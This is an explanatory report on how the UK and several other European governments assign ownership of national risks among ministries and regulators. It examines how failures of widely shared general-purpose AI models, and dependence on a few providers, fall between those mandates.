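# How governments divide up the risks of general-purpose AI, and what falls between ministries

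## How governments assess national risks and decide who owns them

Governments divide responsibility for emergencies among ministries. Each ministry assesses the hazards in its own area, prepares for them and takes charge when one happens. A transport ministry, for example, plans for air accidents, and a health ministry plans for epidemics. Regulators hold legal powers over one industry or kind of activity, such as banking or medicines. This division works better for hazards that begin in one place than for hazards that begin in a technology many industries use at once. General-purpose AI models have become such a technology in the 2020s.

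### One model in many industries

A general-purpose AI model can do many different tasks, and companies build many different products on it. Its developer trains it on an enormous amount of text, images and computer code, which produces a large file of numerical settings called the model's weights. With that one file, a computer can draft a letter, summarise a medical record, write software or answer a question about tax. Most earlier AI systems did one job. A program that looks for tumours in X-rays, for example, is a medical device, so a regulator of medical devices can examine all of it. A general-purpose model doesn't belong to any industry until somebody uses it in one.

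Training the strongest models costs so much that only a few companies do it. Everyone else rents access over the internet, with their software sending requests to computers run by the developer or a cloud company and receiving answers. A bank's complaints assistant, a hospital's note-taking tool and a council's benefits helpline can all use the same model on the same day. The three organisations may have bought these tools from different suppliers under different product names, and may not know that they share a model.

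Correlated failure means errors or breakdowns that hit many users at once because their systems share a model, training data, a supplier or a weakness. If several banks screen payments with the same model and it misses a certain kind of fraud, a criminal who gets past one bank can get past the others. Ordinary software already fails this way. The global IT outage of July 2024 led ministers to add "digital resilience failure" to the list of national risks, according to the UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026).

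Provider dependence means that many organisations rely on a few companies for models, cloud computing or chips and have no quick substitute. This can do harm even if the model makes no mistakes, because its provider can go bankrupt or withdraw the service. *The Amber Book* (2025), the UK central government's handbook for managing crises, already includes, among its examples of a slowly building crisis, growing signs that a supplier of critical public services may become insolvent.

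### From a proposed risk to a plan

The United Kingdom is a useful example because its government publishes much of its method. The full assessment, the National Security Risk Assessment, is classified, but the government also publishes a national risk register, a list of the emergencies it plans for, with scores for likelihood and impact. The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), published on 14 July 2026, contains 87 separate risks and eight linked scenarios. Ministers keep some highly sensitive matters out of the register, so a hazard's absence from it is only weak evidence that the classified assessment omits it too.

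An assessment begins when someone proposes a risk. Departments watch for new dangers in their own policy areas. The Cabinet Office, the central ministry that runs the process, also consults scientists, practitioners and the governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland on what to include. Officials then agree the list and ask the owner of each risk to start work. In an older method note published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), officials wrote that a risk is hard to assess when its description is so specific that parts of the assessment become impossible, or when there is too little evidence. Lack of evidence is a problem for any new technology, because there is little data on failures that have never happened.

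The owner next writes a reasonable worst-case scenario, which is the worst plausible version of the risk, excluding very unlikely extremes. It is meant for planning, not prediction. The scenario for river flooding is a two-week flood in a large urban area that cuts off services such as electricity and telecommunications for several weeks. In the scenario for a pandemic from an unknown pathogen, up to half the population falls ill.

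The choice of scenario matters a great deal because planners prepare for the one they are given. The Cabinet Office acknowledges in *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan* (2026), its report on a year of resilience work, that the pandemic scenario was based on influenza before Covid-19. A pandemic had been on the list of risks for years and had an owner, but the preparations were for a different disease. Officials have since widened their approach to cover all five routes by which a disease can spread.

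Once the scenario is written, the owner gives it two scores from 1 to 5. The scales are the same for every risk in the register, so officials can compare a heatwave with a terrorist attack.

| Score | Likelihood of the scenario | Impact |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | under 0.2% | Minor |
| 2 | 0.2% to 1% | Limited |
| 3 | 1% to 5% | Moderate |
| 4 | 5% to 25% | Significant |
| 5 | over 25% | Catastrophic |

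Each boundary between likelihood bands is five times the one below it, so a hazard can become several times more likely and keep its score. Assessors estimate the chance of an accident or natural hazard scenario within five years, but they use two years for attacks because malicious threats change faster. An attack with a 4% chance of happening within two years scores 3. An accident with the same yearly odds has a chance of about 10% within five years and scores 4. Two outages with the same effects can therefore get different scores depending on whether a criminal or a faulty update caused them.

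Impact covers seven dimensions: human welfare, essential services, the economy, behaviour, security, the international order and the environment. The score depends mainly on the most severe consequences, so a hazard that does moderate harm on all seven does not necessarily outrank one that does catastrophic harm on a single dimension. This may rank hazards that do a little damage in many areas too low.

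Panels of experts from universities, industry, charities and local bodies, each with an independent chair, then review and challenge the scenario and the scores. The UK Government (2025) describes groups for particular kinds of impact, such as essential services, security and behavioural science, in its account of the changes it made after the Covid-19 Inquiry's first report. This review is a serious check on a department that has underrated its own risk, but it does less for a risk that no department has taken on. Although outsiders can suggest such a risk at the start, the panels cannot review it until an owner has produced a scenario.

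The lead department for a risk, called the "lead government department" in British documents, is the ministry responsible for assessing the risk, preparing for it and leading the response. The Cabinet Office designates the leads, usually choosing the department that already makes policy in the field. Its *UK National Leadership for Risk Identification, Emergency Preparedness, Response and Recovery* (2023) lists the leads for 46 types of emergency. For example, the Treasury makes financial policy and so leads on disruption to critical financial services. The lead can change during an emergency. The environment department runs the response to a major flood in England, and the department for housing and local government runs the recovery. The list was still on the Cabinet Office's website in late November 2026, although the housing department had since changed its name.

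For critical services, the table assigns a lead department according to which sector is disrupted, whatever the cause, including cyber attacks, major software failures and broken supply chains. The Treasury leads on a software fault that stops payments, and the health department leads if the same fault hits hospitals. Each lead department is supposed to support the others when it has tools they need.

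The Covid-19 Inquiry called for the centre of government to have a stronger role in emergencies that affect every part of the state, and ministers agreed in part. The Cabinet Office now leads jointly with the relevant department on each "whole-system" risk, such as a pandemic or a national power cut. In a national power cut, the energy department would work with the grid operator to restore supply, every other department would deal with the effects on its own sector, and the Cabinet Office would coordinate them. Ministers declined to move the whole job to the centre, arguing that the departments have the expertise and the working relationships with their industries, and that a second set of planners would blur who was in charge. The Cabinet Office's *Lead Government Department Expectations Set* (November 2026) keeps this division, making the lead department responsible for the risk and other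 departments responsible for its impacts in their own fields.

The Cabinet Office is reviewing the scoring method, partly so that assessors can consider several scenarios for one risk, and will apply the lessons from 2027.

### Acute and chronic risks

These steps apply to acute risks, which are sudden events that need an emergency response, such as a flood, a major fire or a terrorist attack. Chronic risks are long-term challenges that do harm gradually and can make acute risks worse. The government's examples are climate change, antimicrobial resistance (the spread of infections that drugs no longer cure) and the evolving impact of AI. The UK Government covers chronic risks in a separate document, the *Chronic risks analysis*, first published in July 2025, which groups 26 of them under seven themes.

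Officials assess chronic risks by a separate method, so these risks enter the government's test of its emergency readiness mainly through the acute events they aggravate. That test measures 23 response capabilities against planning assumptions drawn from reasonable worst-case scenarios. Owners of acute risks must show at each update how chronic risks feed into theirs, but how well this links the two documents depends on what each owner thinks to include. The Amber Book draws a similar line within a single crisis, between an acute phase that needs urgent decisions and the lasting damage, which is mostly left to ordinary policy once the situation is stable.

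Reliance on AI does not fit neatly into either slow-building or sudden risks. It grows over years as organisations hand work to a model and let the old way of doing it lapse, but the resulting harm may come within hours.

### What a regulator can reach

A sector regulator is a public body with legal powers over one industry or one kind of activity. Parliament grants these powers by statute, which sets out whom the regulator may inspect, order or punish. The Financial Conduct Authority gets its main powers from the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, which forbids firms to carry on certain financial business without permission. The Health and Safety Executive covers one subject, safety at work, across industries. Such laws attach duties to firms in an industry or to a particular use, but seldom to the suppliers of technology that those firms buy.

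When a bank uses an outside company's AI model to answer customers, the financial regulator can hold the bank responsible for the answers and order it to change the system or stop using it. The regulator usually can't make the developer fix the model. A medical regulator is in much the same position with a diagnostic product built on that model. Ten regulators could each oversee their own industry properly without any of them being responsible for assessing what would happen if the model failed in all ten industries at once.

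Finance is a partial exception. Under a 2023 law, the Treasury can designate outside suppliers that the industry depends on as critical third parties, which supervisors may then oversee. But this power covers only the services these suppliers provide to finance.

Lead departments get their responsibilities from the Cabinet Office and regulators get theirs from Acts of Parliament, so there may be gaps between the two. Being named the lead on a hazard does not in itself give a department legal power over the companies that cause it.

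### Four ways a hazard can fall between mandates

A mandate gap exists when no public body has both the duty to assess a hazard as a whole and the power to act on it. Such gaps existed before AI, and they arise in four ways.

1. Nobody owns the hazard. The Cabinet Office allows for rare emergencies in which it is unclear which department should lead, and it must then advise the prime minister on whom to appoint.
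2. Several bodies own parts of the hazard and nobody adds them up. Eight UK departments each assess strikes in their own services, from fuel supply to prisons, and the table of leads assigns none of them the risk of strikes in all those services together.
3. A body assesses the hazard but cannot act. The Met Office, the national weather service, assesses severe space weather, while the power to protect the electricity network, aircraft and satellites lies with three departments.
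4. Officials record the hazard in a form that triggers no planning. Antimicrobial resistance has an entry among the chronic risks, and an entry there does not set off the scenario, scores and response plan that follow from a place on the register.

None of these arrangements is a failure in itself. The division over space weather is sensible, because forecasters understand the sun and the energy department understands the grid, and the table makes clear who acts on a forecast. Resistant infections have a national action plan that was developed separately from the risk register. The danger comes from a hazard that has the same structure but no such table or plan, for example one where a warning is issued and no department is responsible for acting on it.

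In November 2026 the House of Lords National Resilience Committee, in *Are we ready?*, judged most resilience plans out of date because they deal with emergencies such as a power cut or a cyber attack one at a time, and not with several that coincide or set each other off. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, had earlier asked the government to examine such combinations, for example an attack on a NATO member at the same time as cyber attacks on Britain's electricity and telecommunications. The government has conceded some of the criticism. It has mapped existing plans for knock-on effects and is introducing software that shows departments how simultaneous risks interact.

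Officials can also give one department responsibility for a shared input. Many industries need chemicals, and the table makes the business department responsible for preventing disruption to their supply in England and for coordinating the response when several sectors suffer. Other departments deal with the effects downstream. For severe storms, the Cabinet Office coordinates from the outset if it expects effects across sectors. Both arrangements exist because somebody had already recognised the hazard as a single problem. The Cabinet Office also steps in when no lead is clear, but this is a weaker protection because by then the emergency has begun and no department has written a scenario or tested a plan for it.

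## AI in the United Kingdom's national risk registers

AI has been on the British government's public list of national risks since 2023, but only as a chronic risk, so it has no worst-case scenario, no scores and no lead department of its own. The July 2026 register has a new entry for a large digital failure, which might cover some breakdowns of AI models. The science ministry also kept a separate AI risk register, which it promised in 2024 to publish.

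### How AI entered the register

AI first appeared in the UK Government's *National Risk Register 2023*, which listed it as a chronic risk. In the foreword, the minister wrote that technologies such as AI were transforming the world and brought opportunities but also "a number of risks".

In the same edition, officials treated the loss of certain companies as an acute risk, with separate entries for the failure of a major provider of adult social care, the insolvency of suppliers of critical services to the public sector, and insolvencies that affect the fuel supply. An AI developer that sold directly to government departments might come under the entry on suppliers to the public sector if it went bankrupt. That entry seems less likely to cover a developer whose customers were banks, or one that stayed solvent but withdrew a model.

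In the foreword to the UK Government's *UK National Risk Register 2025* (2025), the minister cited the 2024 CrowdStrike outage, caused by a security company's faulty update, as a sign of how widely a technology failure can affect essential services. AI's classification did not change. Jarvis (2026), a Cabinet Office minister, confirmed in the written parliamentary answer *Artificial Intelligence* that the 2025 register treated it as a chronic risk.

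### Two chronic risks without scores

The July 2025 Chronic Risks Analysis, by the Cabinet Office and the Government Office for Science, gives the fullest public account of AI as a national risk. Of its 26 risks, the two most relevant here are the "impacts from use and capability" of AI, and the dominance of global technology companies and the resulting "concentration of risk".

The UK Government did not score either chronic risk for likelihood or impact because it considers the usual estimates less effective for risks that are systemic and long-lasting. Officials instead reviewed the research, ran workshops on possible futures and mapped which chronic and acute risks were likely to affect each other.

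Leaving AI unscored as a chronic risk is reasonable up to a point. A probability needs an event and a period, such as a river flood within five years, and "the impact of AI" is not an event. But a chronic risk can produce events that officials score. Climate change has no score, but the 2026 register's chart of likelihood and impact includes heatwaves and three kinds of flooding. The equivalent for AI would be a particular event that reliance on it could cause, such as a week without a widely used model.

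The AI entry concentrates on frontier AI, the most capable models that can do a wide range of tasks, so it is largely about general-purpose models. It covers biased outputs, privacy, copyright, disinformation, fraud, child abuse images, job losses, a shrinking tax base and energy use. It also covers data poisoning, in which attackers insert harmful data to skew what a model produces. Officials note that a few large companies dominate the market, but they do not discuss what would happen if many organisations depended on the same model and it failed.

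The only acute risks in the entry's diagram of connections to other risks are cyber attacks and attacks with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. In both cases somebody uses AI to do harm on purpose. The diagram includes no accidents, and neither do the entry's three example vulnerabilities, which are biased data, the automation of repetitive jobs, and easier cyber attacks.

Provider dependence appears in the entry on dominant technology companies. Officials write that reliance on a small group of providers creates operational, financial and security vulnerabilities. Their main evidence is cloud computing, where two companies controlled 70% to 90% of the UK market in 2023 and customers may feel locked in. The entry has little about AI models, but according to one line in its diagram, dominant companies have more money to develop AI, which "concentrates AI risk". A matching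 line in the AI entry refers to global technology companies owning most frontier tools. The hazard of a shared model is therefore relevant to both entries, but officials develop it in neither.

The two entries also point to different public bodies. The example mitigations for dominant companies are mostly about competition. The Competition and Markets Authority, which enforces competition law, has new powers under a 2024 Act to make powerful digital firms treat customers fairly, and was investigating cloud services. The government's industrial strategy also aims for the UK to have its first trillion-dollar technology business by 2035. Such measures could make it easier to change supplier over several years, but they would do little for a hospital whose supplier suddenly failed.

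The examples for AI are the AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models and advises on their risks; the NHS AI Lab, which brought the health service together with researchers and companies; and the Laboratory for AI Security Research, which works with universities, industry and the intelligence agencies. None of the three is a regulator. Officials caution that everything on the list is an example of activity and may not represent current policy, so being listed does not make the competition authority or the institute the owner of either risk.

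The government plans to publish a new analysis before the end of this Parliament, which can run until 2029. In April 2026, four MPs from four parties wrote to ministers asking them to give Parliament and the public the analysis behind their management of these technology risks (Berry, Collins and colleagues, 2026). The MPs also wanted the government to lead a national debate on how dependent the country is on digital technology.

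### The 2026 register and its digital failure entry

The July 2026 edition kept AI among the chronic risks. In its guide to the register, the UK Government says that officials continue to monitor how AI affects the acute risks. It again uses an attack as its example, saying that AI can automate cyber attacks, which makes them faster and lets less skilled people carry them out. Darren Jones, the minister who presented the register, made the same point to Parliament.

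Defence Online (2026) counted seven new risks in the register, including cyber attacks on data infrastructure, water infrastructure and police systems. The register also includes national disruption to data infrastructure (entry 41) and "digital resilience failure" (entry 42). In the guide, officials group these two entries with the one on attacks against data infrastructure under the heading "technology and AI", and explain that advances in both have made the country reliant on vulnerable systems. This is the closest the published register comes to treating dependence on AI as a possible cause of an emergency.

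The scope of entry 42 matters for the question of shared models. Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings* describes the scenario as a "digital outage", a mass failure of IT systems like the one CrowdStrike caused. It would shut down communications, emergency services, transport, border control, financial systems and broadcasting, and many smartphones and other smart devices would stop working.

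The guide's chart appears to give entry 42 a likelihood of 5% to 25% and a "significant" impact. This is a score of 4 on both scales, the same as severe space weather and outbreaks of emerging infectious diseases. Infosecurity Magazine gives wider ranges, from 1% to over 25% for likelihood and from moderate to catastrophic for impact. Both ranges are centred on a score of 4, so they probably show how uncertain the assessors were. The entry is new, and they had one large recent case to draw on.

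An AI model's failure could fit this scenario if it stopped services. If thousands of organisations relied on a model running on one developer's computers and those computers went down, call centres, payment checks and hospital administration could all stop at once, as they would after a bad software update. A plan for entry 42 would help, even if it was written without AI in mind. Entry 41 might also apply if the cause was a failure in the data centres where the model runs.

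The fit is much worse if the model keeps running but gives wrong answers. A model that began misreading figures after an update could put errors into loan decisions, medical notes and benefit letters for weeks, and each organisation might assume the fault was its own. The response to an outage begins when services stop, but here somebody would first have to notice that seemingly unrelated mistakes had a common cause. Fixing the model would not correct the decisions already made.

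The government responds to such gaps by arguing that it prepares for consequences that many risks share, such as disruption to essential services. This is a good argument for hazards that cause familiar kinds of disruption, since emergency generators work whether a storm or sabotage cut the power. It is weaker when a trusted system gives wrong answers, because the usual preparations assume that people know they are in an emergency.

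Owners of acute risks must show how chronic risks, including AI, feed into theirs. The owner of a rail accident scenario, for example, would have to consider what AI might do to signalling. This can reveal a sector's dependence on AI, but it starts from events already on the register. If dozens of owners each reported a modest dependence on the same model, someone would have to compare the reports to find the larger risk. Jarvis (2026), answering another question about simultaneous emergencies in *National Security*, said that policy makers are encouraged at each update to identify linked and compound risks. This is a weaker instruction than the one about chronic risks, which owners must follow.

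### A faulty model and the list of lead departments

The UK Government's list of lead departments, *The Roles of Lead Government Departments, Devolved Administrations and Other Public Bodies* (2023), dates from 18 August 2023, almost three years before entry 42. None of its 46 types of emergency is a failure of AI. A faulty model would count as a "major software failure", a cause of disruption for which the lead department depends on the sector affected.

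Suppose a developer updates a general-purpose model and the new version mishandles numbers. A bank's assistant misstates customers' balances, a hospital's note-taking tool records wrong doses, and a telecoms company's engineers load faulty settings that the model wrote. The list would divide the emergency as follows.

| Where the harm appears | Lead for assessing the risk and responding |
|---|---|
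| Banks and payments | The Treasury, for the whole UK |
| Hospitals and social care | The health department in England, and the Scottish, Welsh and Northern Irish governments elsewhere |
| Telecoms networks | The science department, for the whole UK |
| Government services with no other entry | The relevant devolved government if the service is devolved; otherwise no named lead, with the Cabinet Office supporting the response |
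| The model and its developer | No entry |

Each of these leads has a duty to look out for new risks in its own area and could do its part competently. But the evidence of a common cause would be spread among them, and nobody on the list is assigned to contact the developer on behalf of all the sectors.

The list also makes other departments responsible for the effects of a disruption on their own sectors. This works when the disruption starts in a sector that has a lead department. If a telecoms failure stops card payments, the science department leads on telecoms and the Treasury deals with the payments. In the case of the faulty model, the disruption to banks, hospitals and telecoms companies starts at a company that has no entry on the list.

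If it was unclear which department should lead, the Cabinet Office would have to advise on a choice. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which made AI policy, would have been the natural candidate to lead on a failure that began with an AI model, even without a register entry in its name.

DSIT no longer exists. In 2026 ministers split its work between a new business and science department, a new digital and culture department and the Cabinet Office, according to the UK Government's page *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology*. The Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) announced the wider reorganisation on 22 July 2026, eight days after the new register came out. Ball (2026) wrote in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* that the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, had scattered technology policy across government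 and that experts were divided over the early changes.

The 2023 list gives DSIT the lead on telecoms and on most disruption to space services. Some successor must have inherited these duties, but the list does not show which. This may soon be fixed, since officials can update a table quickly. For AI, the move could be an improvement. MLex's *UK shifts AI policy in departmental reorganization, scraps tech ministry* reported that AI policy, and the government's dealings with the AI Security Institute, were moving to the Cabinet Office. The Cabinet Office also runs the national risk assessment and designates the lead departments, so the officials who understand AI would work in the same department as those who assign risks.

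### The science department's AI risk register

Before its abolition, DSIT came closer than any other ministry to assessing AI hazards as a whole. In autumn 2023 it set up the Central AI Risk Function, a team of policy makers and AI experts, to identify, assess and prepare for the risks. The team kept an AI risk register. The minister Clark (2024) told Parliament in the written answer *Artificial Intelligence* that the register identifies individual risks to national security, the economy and society, and helps the government reduce their likelihood and impact.

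Other answers, from February 2024, describe how the team worked. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Bhatti (2024), another DSIT minister, explained that it would look at factors that cut across many risks, such as what models can do, how widely organisations adopt them and how developers release them. The team would also consider how far existing defences reduce a risk and where gaps remain. This method could plausibly detect a shared-model hazard, because widespread adoption of one model is a cross-cutting factor.

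According to Bhatti (2024), the team then found an owner for each risk elsewhere in government, while DSIT took responsibility for "cross-cutting mitigations". This nominally gave DSIT a duty to look at AI across all sectors, but Bhatti also said that in many cases it was neither the lead department nor the owner of the risk. When an MP asked whether there was a deadline for taking action once a risk was on the register, he gave none and said that the right plan depended on the nature of the risk.

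DSIT could use the register to persuade a regulator to act or to ask a ministry to prepare. But like any lead department, it would have needed separate legal authority to make a developer repair a model or keep an old version running.

Outsiders cannot check how well any of this worked, because the government appears not to have published the register. It had committed to publication in a white paper. Early in 2024 an MP asked how many risks the register contained. DSIT gave no number but said that publication would "commence from Spring 2024". In December, after a general election in July had brought in a new government, a member of the House of Lords asked whether ministers still intended to introduce the register, and when. Vallance (2024) replied that it had existed since 2023 and that the government was "considering how best to engage the wider public", but gave no date.

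In February 2026, an MP asked whether the next National Risk Register would include loss-of-control scenarios, in which an AI system acts outside human control and people cannot readily regain it. Jarvis did not say that it would. He pointed to DSIT's internal AI risk register, which he said covered "the full spectrum of AI risks", including these scenarios. The public register published five months later still classed AI as a chronic risk.

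It is unclear how an entry in the AI register affects the national assessment. When an MP asked who the chief risk officer for national security was at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), a DSIT minister named no one and replied that the department's senior managers and audit committee regularly reviewed the national risks that fell to it (Narayan, 2025, *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology*). None of the ministers said in their answers that a place on the AI register means that a risk gets a worst-case scenario or a tested plan.

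### What the unpublished documents could change

The classified assessment might contain a scenario for the failure of a widely used model, with scores and an owner. If so, the UK would have assigned responsibility for that hazard without telling the public. The register leaves out sensitive matters, and officials also removed a small number of emergency types from the list of lead departments on national security grounds. They have withheld the analysis of one chronic risk, end-to-end encryption, while they review it.

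Secrecy is a less convincing reason for leaving out an accidental AI failure than for leaving out an attack. The government published a scenario for a national digital outage, and publishing one for an accident with a shared model would reveal little more to an enemy. It seems more likely that officials count such an accident as one cause of the risk in entry 42, or have left it to the AI risk register.

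One parliamentary answer suggests that the private documents are also divided by risk. The UK Government said that the department concerned "has not made an overall assessment" of the country's resilience to losing digital services. Instead, the department assesses the most significant risks to digital infrastructure through the classified process, while Ofcom, the communications regulator, checks that telecoms companies meet their legal security duties. The statement covers both published and unpublished work, but it concerns digital services in general, so it does not rule out a narrower study of AI.

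The AI risk register could change this assessment more. If it has an entry for one model causing failures in many sectors, the important details would be who owns the risk and whether they have a plan. An entry with no owner would confirm the gap, as would one that the Central AI Risk Function had divided among ten ministries without tracking the combined risk. Risk owners' reports on how AI affects their own emergencies would also help, because comparing them could show which suppliers recur.

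Even a good secret scenario would have limited use on its own. The register is meant to help both ministries and businesses plan, and banks, hospitals and telecoms companies would have to keep a second model ready or retain staff who can do the work by hand. Departments would need to share enough of the scenario for these organisations to prepare.

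## AI in other countries' national risk assessments

Other European governments treat AI differently in their risk assessments. Ireland lists it as a strategic risk, the Dutch security services have written a separate analysis of it, and Switzerland leaves it out of the 44 hazards it scores. In 2025 the European Union promised its own assessment, which could cover hazards that cross both borders and industries.

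The table compares the three countries. A dash marks an open question and does not mean that the government has ignored the subject.

| Question | Ireland | Netherlands | Switzerland |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is AI an entry of its own? | Yes, with "other advanced technologies" | It has its own analysis, as something that strengthens other threats | No, it appears only as a driver of other risks |
| Is it scored? | – | – | No |
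| Who is responsible? | The prime minister's office compiles the list | The security services wrote the analysis | The civil protection office runs the assessment; AI has no entry and so no lead office |
| Are failures shared across sectors considered? | Yes, for cyber attacks and IT failures | – | Yes, for links between the 44 hazards |
| Is dependence on a few suppliers considered? | Yes, for digital supply chains and gas | Yes, for AI | For fuel and a mobile network, but not for AI |

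### Where AI appears

Ireland has two assessments called the National Risk Assessment, according to the OECD. The office of the Taoiseach, the prime minister, has produced one, an overview of strategic risks, almost every year since 2014. The office's staff look for early signs of future problems and sort the risks into categories. The Department of Defence runs the other every three years.

The Government of Ireland's *National Risk Assessment 2024* (2024) lists 24 risks, including "Artificial Intelligence and other advanced technologies". Officials put it in the technological group, along with energy security, digital exclusion, cyber security, and chemical, biological and nuclear threats. Listing AI separately from cyber security is useful because it lets the assessment cover harm that involves no attacker. In the previous edition, officials had already warned that AI could reshape jobs,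 create political instability and help people spread conspiracies, according to Hot Press' *National Risk Assessment report outlines challenges facing Ireland* (2023).

These are mostly slow social effects, which Britain would call chronic, and none is a sudden event such as the loss of a widely used model.

In the Netherlands, the National Coordinator for Counterterrorism and Security, a government office, commissioned the Analistennetwerk Nationale Veiligheid to write the *Rijksbrede Risicoanalyse Nationale Veiligheid* (2022), a government-wide analysis of threats to national security. The network consists of seven organisations, including the public health institute, a foreign policy institute, an economic research bureau and both intelligence services. In its *Trendanalyse Nationale Veiligheid 2024* (2024), the network looked for recent developments relevant to the threats it had assessed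 two years earlier.

Unlike the British expert panels, the Dutch standing network can study a hazard that no ministry has taken responsibility for, but it can't make anyone prepare for it.

In December 2024, the Dutch security services published their analysis of AI, *Versterkte dreigingen in een wereld vol kunstmatige intelligentie* ("Strengthened threats in a world full of artificial intelligence"). It describes AI as a "system technology", a Dutch policy term for inventions such as electricity that spread through the whole economy. It then goes through the country's security interests in turn, including its territory, physical safety, economy and environment. Under territorial security, for example, it covers AI in warfare and hackers' use of language models.

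A risk assessment that starts with the interests that could be harmed suits AI, because AI is used in every industry. A ministry asked about its own risks will look for AI in its own field, while someone asked about threats to the whole economy is more likely to notice that many fields rely on the same companies.

### How Switzerland chose its 44 hazards

The Swiss assessment is the clearest case of a detailed public method that leaves AI out. Switzerland's Federal Office for Civil Protection (BABS) has published four editions since 2013. The latest, *Katastrophen und Notlagen Schweiz 2025* ("Disasters and Emergencies in Switzerland"), came out in February 2026. It covers hazards ranging from hail, earthquakes and invasive plants to dam accidents, a smallpox attack and an armed conflict on Swiss soil.

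BABS begins with a broad catalogue of hazards, which it revises with federal offices, cantons, scientists and businesses. It then consults the offices responsible and picks the hazards that need a full scenario. A hazard qualifies if it has already caused an emergency in Switzerland, if it has done great damage abroad and could happen in Switzerland too, or if it could cause an emergency. BABS excludes everyday accidents and financial crises. It also excludes espionage, weapons proliferation and organised crime, which the intelligence service and federal police cover in their own reports.

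A serious failure of a widely used AI model could meet the last of these criteria. BABS does not say why AI has no scenario, though it had looked at the subject. Its choice of hazards draws on a series of trend studies by the Center for Security Studies at ETH Zürich. The center's *Trendanalyse Bevölkerungsschutz 2035* (2024) covers 12 trends that matter for civil protection, with a chapter on big data and AI and others on growing dependence on supplies and "hyperconnectivity".

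A lack of past cases does not seem a sufficient explanation. BABS bases its scenarios on known events as far as possible, but it admits that it has neither experience nor statistics for solar storms and radioactive "dirty bombs". It scored both using experts' estimates. It also scored a radioactive release from a nuclear power station, which the regulator expects about once in 830,000 years.

BABS added three hazards to the 2025 edition after feedback from users and talks with the responsible offices: rockslides, flooding caused by heavy rain, and a shortage of natural gas. As confirmation that these hazards matter, it cites recent events such as the threat of an energy shortage in the winter of 2022 and the rockslide that hit the village of Blatten in 2025. AI has caused no comparable emergency in Switzerland. A method that responds to events and requests will tend to include a new technology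 only after something has gone wrong or somebody has pressed for it.

Had BABS included AI, officials and specialists would have sketched three versions of an event, labelled considerable, large and extreme, and described the large one in detail. A workshop of seven to 20 experts would then have scored that version. The experts first make their own estimates, then discuss them and agree on a value. For accidents and natural hazards, they estimate how often the event would happen. For deliberate acts, they instead judge how plausible the event is, based on the attackers' intentions and abilities and whether the plan is feasible.

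The experts also estimate 12 kinds of damage to people, the environment, the economy and society, which BABS converts into Swiss francs. Dividing the total by the average number of years between events gives an expected yearly loss. A pandemic, expected about every 30 years and costing 100 to 300 billion francs, comes to roughly 8.8 billion francs a year. A power cut lasting two to four days in several cantons is about as frequent but costs 3 to 10 billion francs, or around 260 million a year.

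This scale would easily capture an AI outage that stopped trains or emergency calls, because one of its 12 damage indicators measures interruptions to 20 goods and services, including drinking water, medicines, electricity, telecoms, post and railways. The 20 do not include cloud computing or payments, although assessors can add a service that matters for a particular hazard. Harm from a model that kept running but gave wrong answers would be recorded, if at all, as economic damage or lost trust in the state.

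The choice of hazards also affects planning in the cantons. In a 2025 survey, 20 of the 26 told BABS they use the federal scenarios as a guide when writing their own. A canton that wanted to prepare for an AI failure would have no federal scenario to work from.

About 265 experts contributed to the 2025 edition, 68% of them from public bodies, 26% from business and 6% from science. BABS chose them to suit each scenario, so an AI specialist was unlikely to take part unless a scenario involved AI.

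### Dependence on a few suppliers

Of these governments, the Dutch come closest to naming provider dependence as a hazard of AI itself. Under economic security, *Versterkte dreigingen in een wereld vol kunstmatige intelligentie* has one section on dependence on large technology companies and another on dependence on the countries that supply AI technology. A hospital can prepare for its supplier's bankruptcy by signing a second contract with a competitor, but it could lose both suppliers at once if they are in the same country and that country's government restricts exports.

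Filing the subject under economic security invites slow remedies, such as supporting domestic firms, much as the British entry on dominant technology companies does.

Irish planners have considered a sudden loss of gas supply. According to The Irish Times' *‘Mass influx’ of refugees due to European war seen as potential risk* (2024), officials noted in a national assessment that Ireland has no gas storage of its own and gets most of its natural gas from a single source in Scotland. Their worst case is a coordinated attack on both pipelines that connect Ireland to the UK. An equivalent assessment for AI would need to establish which models public services rely on, whether there are backups, and what could cut off access.

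The Swiss estimates show how much a substitute can limit the effects of a disruption. The experts considered oil shortages likely but expected only limited effects on society, because Switzerland keeps compulsory stocks. They reached a similar result for a software fault that shuts down one large mobile operator's network for three days at the start of a working week. Emergency calls still get through because phones can switch to other operators' networks. An organisation cannot stockpile an AI service that it rents over the internet, so the nearest equivalent is a second model that it has tested in advance, or one whose weights it can keep on its own computers.

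BABS also removed a scenario from the previous edition, the total failure of a data centre with the loss of all its data, and did not replace it. The responsible office advised that such a failure was still possible in principle, but that developments such as cloud services had made the scenario out of date, and BABS judged it less important for civil protection than other hazards.

The reasoning is sound for an organisation that once kept all its data in one building. A cloud company can store copies in several places, so a fire in one of them is less likely to destroy everything. But when many organisations move to the same few cloud companies, a fault at one company can affect all its customers. Five months later the British government did the opposite and gave national disruption to data infrastructure its own entry. The two scenarios differ, so both decisions may be reasonable, but after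 the change Switzerland has no scored scenario for the failure of a shared computing provider.

### Failures that spread between sectors

Ireland's strongest work on failures across sectors concerns cyber security. The National Cyber Security Centre's *2025 National Cyber Risk Assessment* defines systemic cyber risk as the risk of an event in one part of the country's critical infrastructure whose effects spread to other parts and seriously harm public health or safety, the economy or national security. The event can be an attack, a technical failure, a human error or a natural hazard such as a flood.

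The centre first identifies the functions that the country cannot do without. It then finds the organisations that provide them, rates how critical each one is, and looks for ways a failure could spread. Officials warn that critical sectors depend on each other through complex and often opaque supply chains with many vendors, so a single event could have cascading effects. They name supply chain security as one of three systemic risks, alongside international tensions and changing technology.

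Because this method begins with functions instead of ministries, it is more likely to find a supplier that several industries share. It fits AI imperfectly for two reasons. Systemic risk in this sense requires delay, disruption, breakdown or loss, and a model that gives wrong answers may not cause any of these at first. The definition also describes trouble that starts in one place and spreads to others, whereas a correlated failure affects many users at once. Officials could cover correlated failures by counting the model itself as part of the infrastructure.

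The NCSC (2026) has since produced a separate assessment of the cyber security risks of using AI, including large language models (general-purpose models trained mainly on text). It covers the public sector, meaning bodies that the government establishes, funds or controls, so it would include a public hospital but not a private bank using the same model.

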